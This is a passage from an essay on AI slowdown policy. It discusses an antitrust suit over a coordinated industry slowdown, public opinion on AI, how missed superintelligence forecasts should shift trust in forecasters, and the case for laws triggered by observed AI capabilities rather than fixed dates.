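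Companies that try to slow down together also face legal risk. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. A law requiring every company to slow down would remove much of this risk, which is a good reason to prefer it to a private agreement. The November lawsuit could discourage public warnings. If courts treat such warnings as admissions, company lawyers will advise leaders to stop giving them, and outsiders will learn less about what insiders fear.

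### What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they don't necessarily expect superintelligence soon. They may be concerned about AI's effects on jobs or schools, and even those who worry about human survival may consider the threat unlikely or fifty years away.

Public opinion suggests politicians could slow AI down without offending most voters. Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, have stressed the need for regulation.

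### What missed dates would cost

Public support may not survive a run of missed dates. The more confident a forecast was, the more trust the forecaster should lose when it misses. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 while the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first forecaster will have given the actual outcome a 50% chance and the second a 95% chance. The reader's trust, split evenly before, should then be about 34% in the first forecaster and 66% in the second. If the first forecaster had said 95%, as Musk in effect does about AI and digital work, the first forecaster's share would fall to 5%.

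The reaction to *AI 2027* showed that few people judge forecasts this carefully. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, many will conclude that the danger was imaginary, even though the group's forecasts allowed for that outcome. A successful slowdown would also look much like a false alarm, because the disaster it prevented would never happen.

Williams gives the best reason to act despite this worry. He is broadly sceptical of imminent superintelligence, partly because extraordinary events are rare. But he thinks the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions because no argument against it is conclusive. If sceptics are right only about the speed and scale of the change, preparation that comes too early will still be useful later. A government that trained evaluators for an arrival in 2028 would still need them if superintelligence came in 2038.

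His argument gives less support to an immediate pause. If a pause proved unnecessary, people would have lost several years of benefits, and governments would find it harder to impose another one when the danger was real. The decision table leaves out this harm from false alarms. Governments can reduce it by tying strict measures to observations instead of dates. For example, a law that took effect once independent evaluators found that AI had tripled the pace of AI research would not be discredited if that hadn't happened by 1 January 2029.
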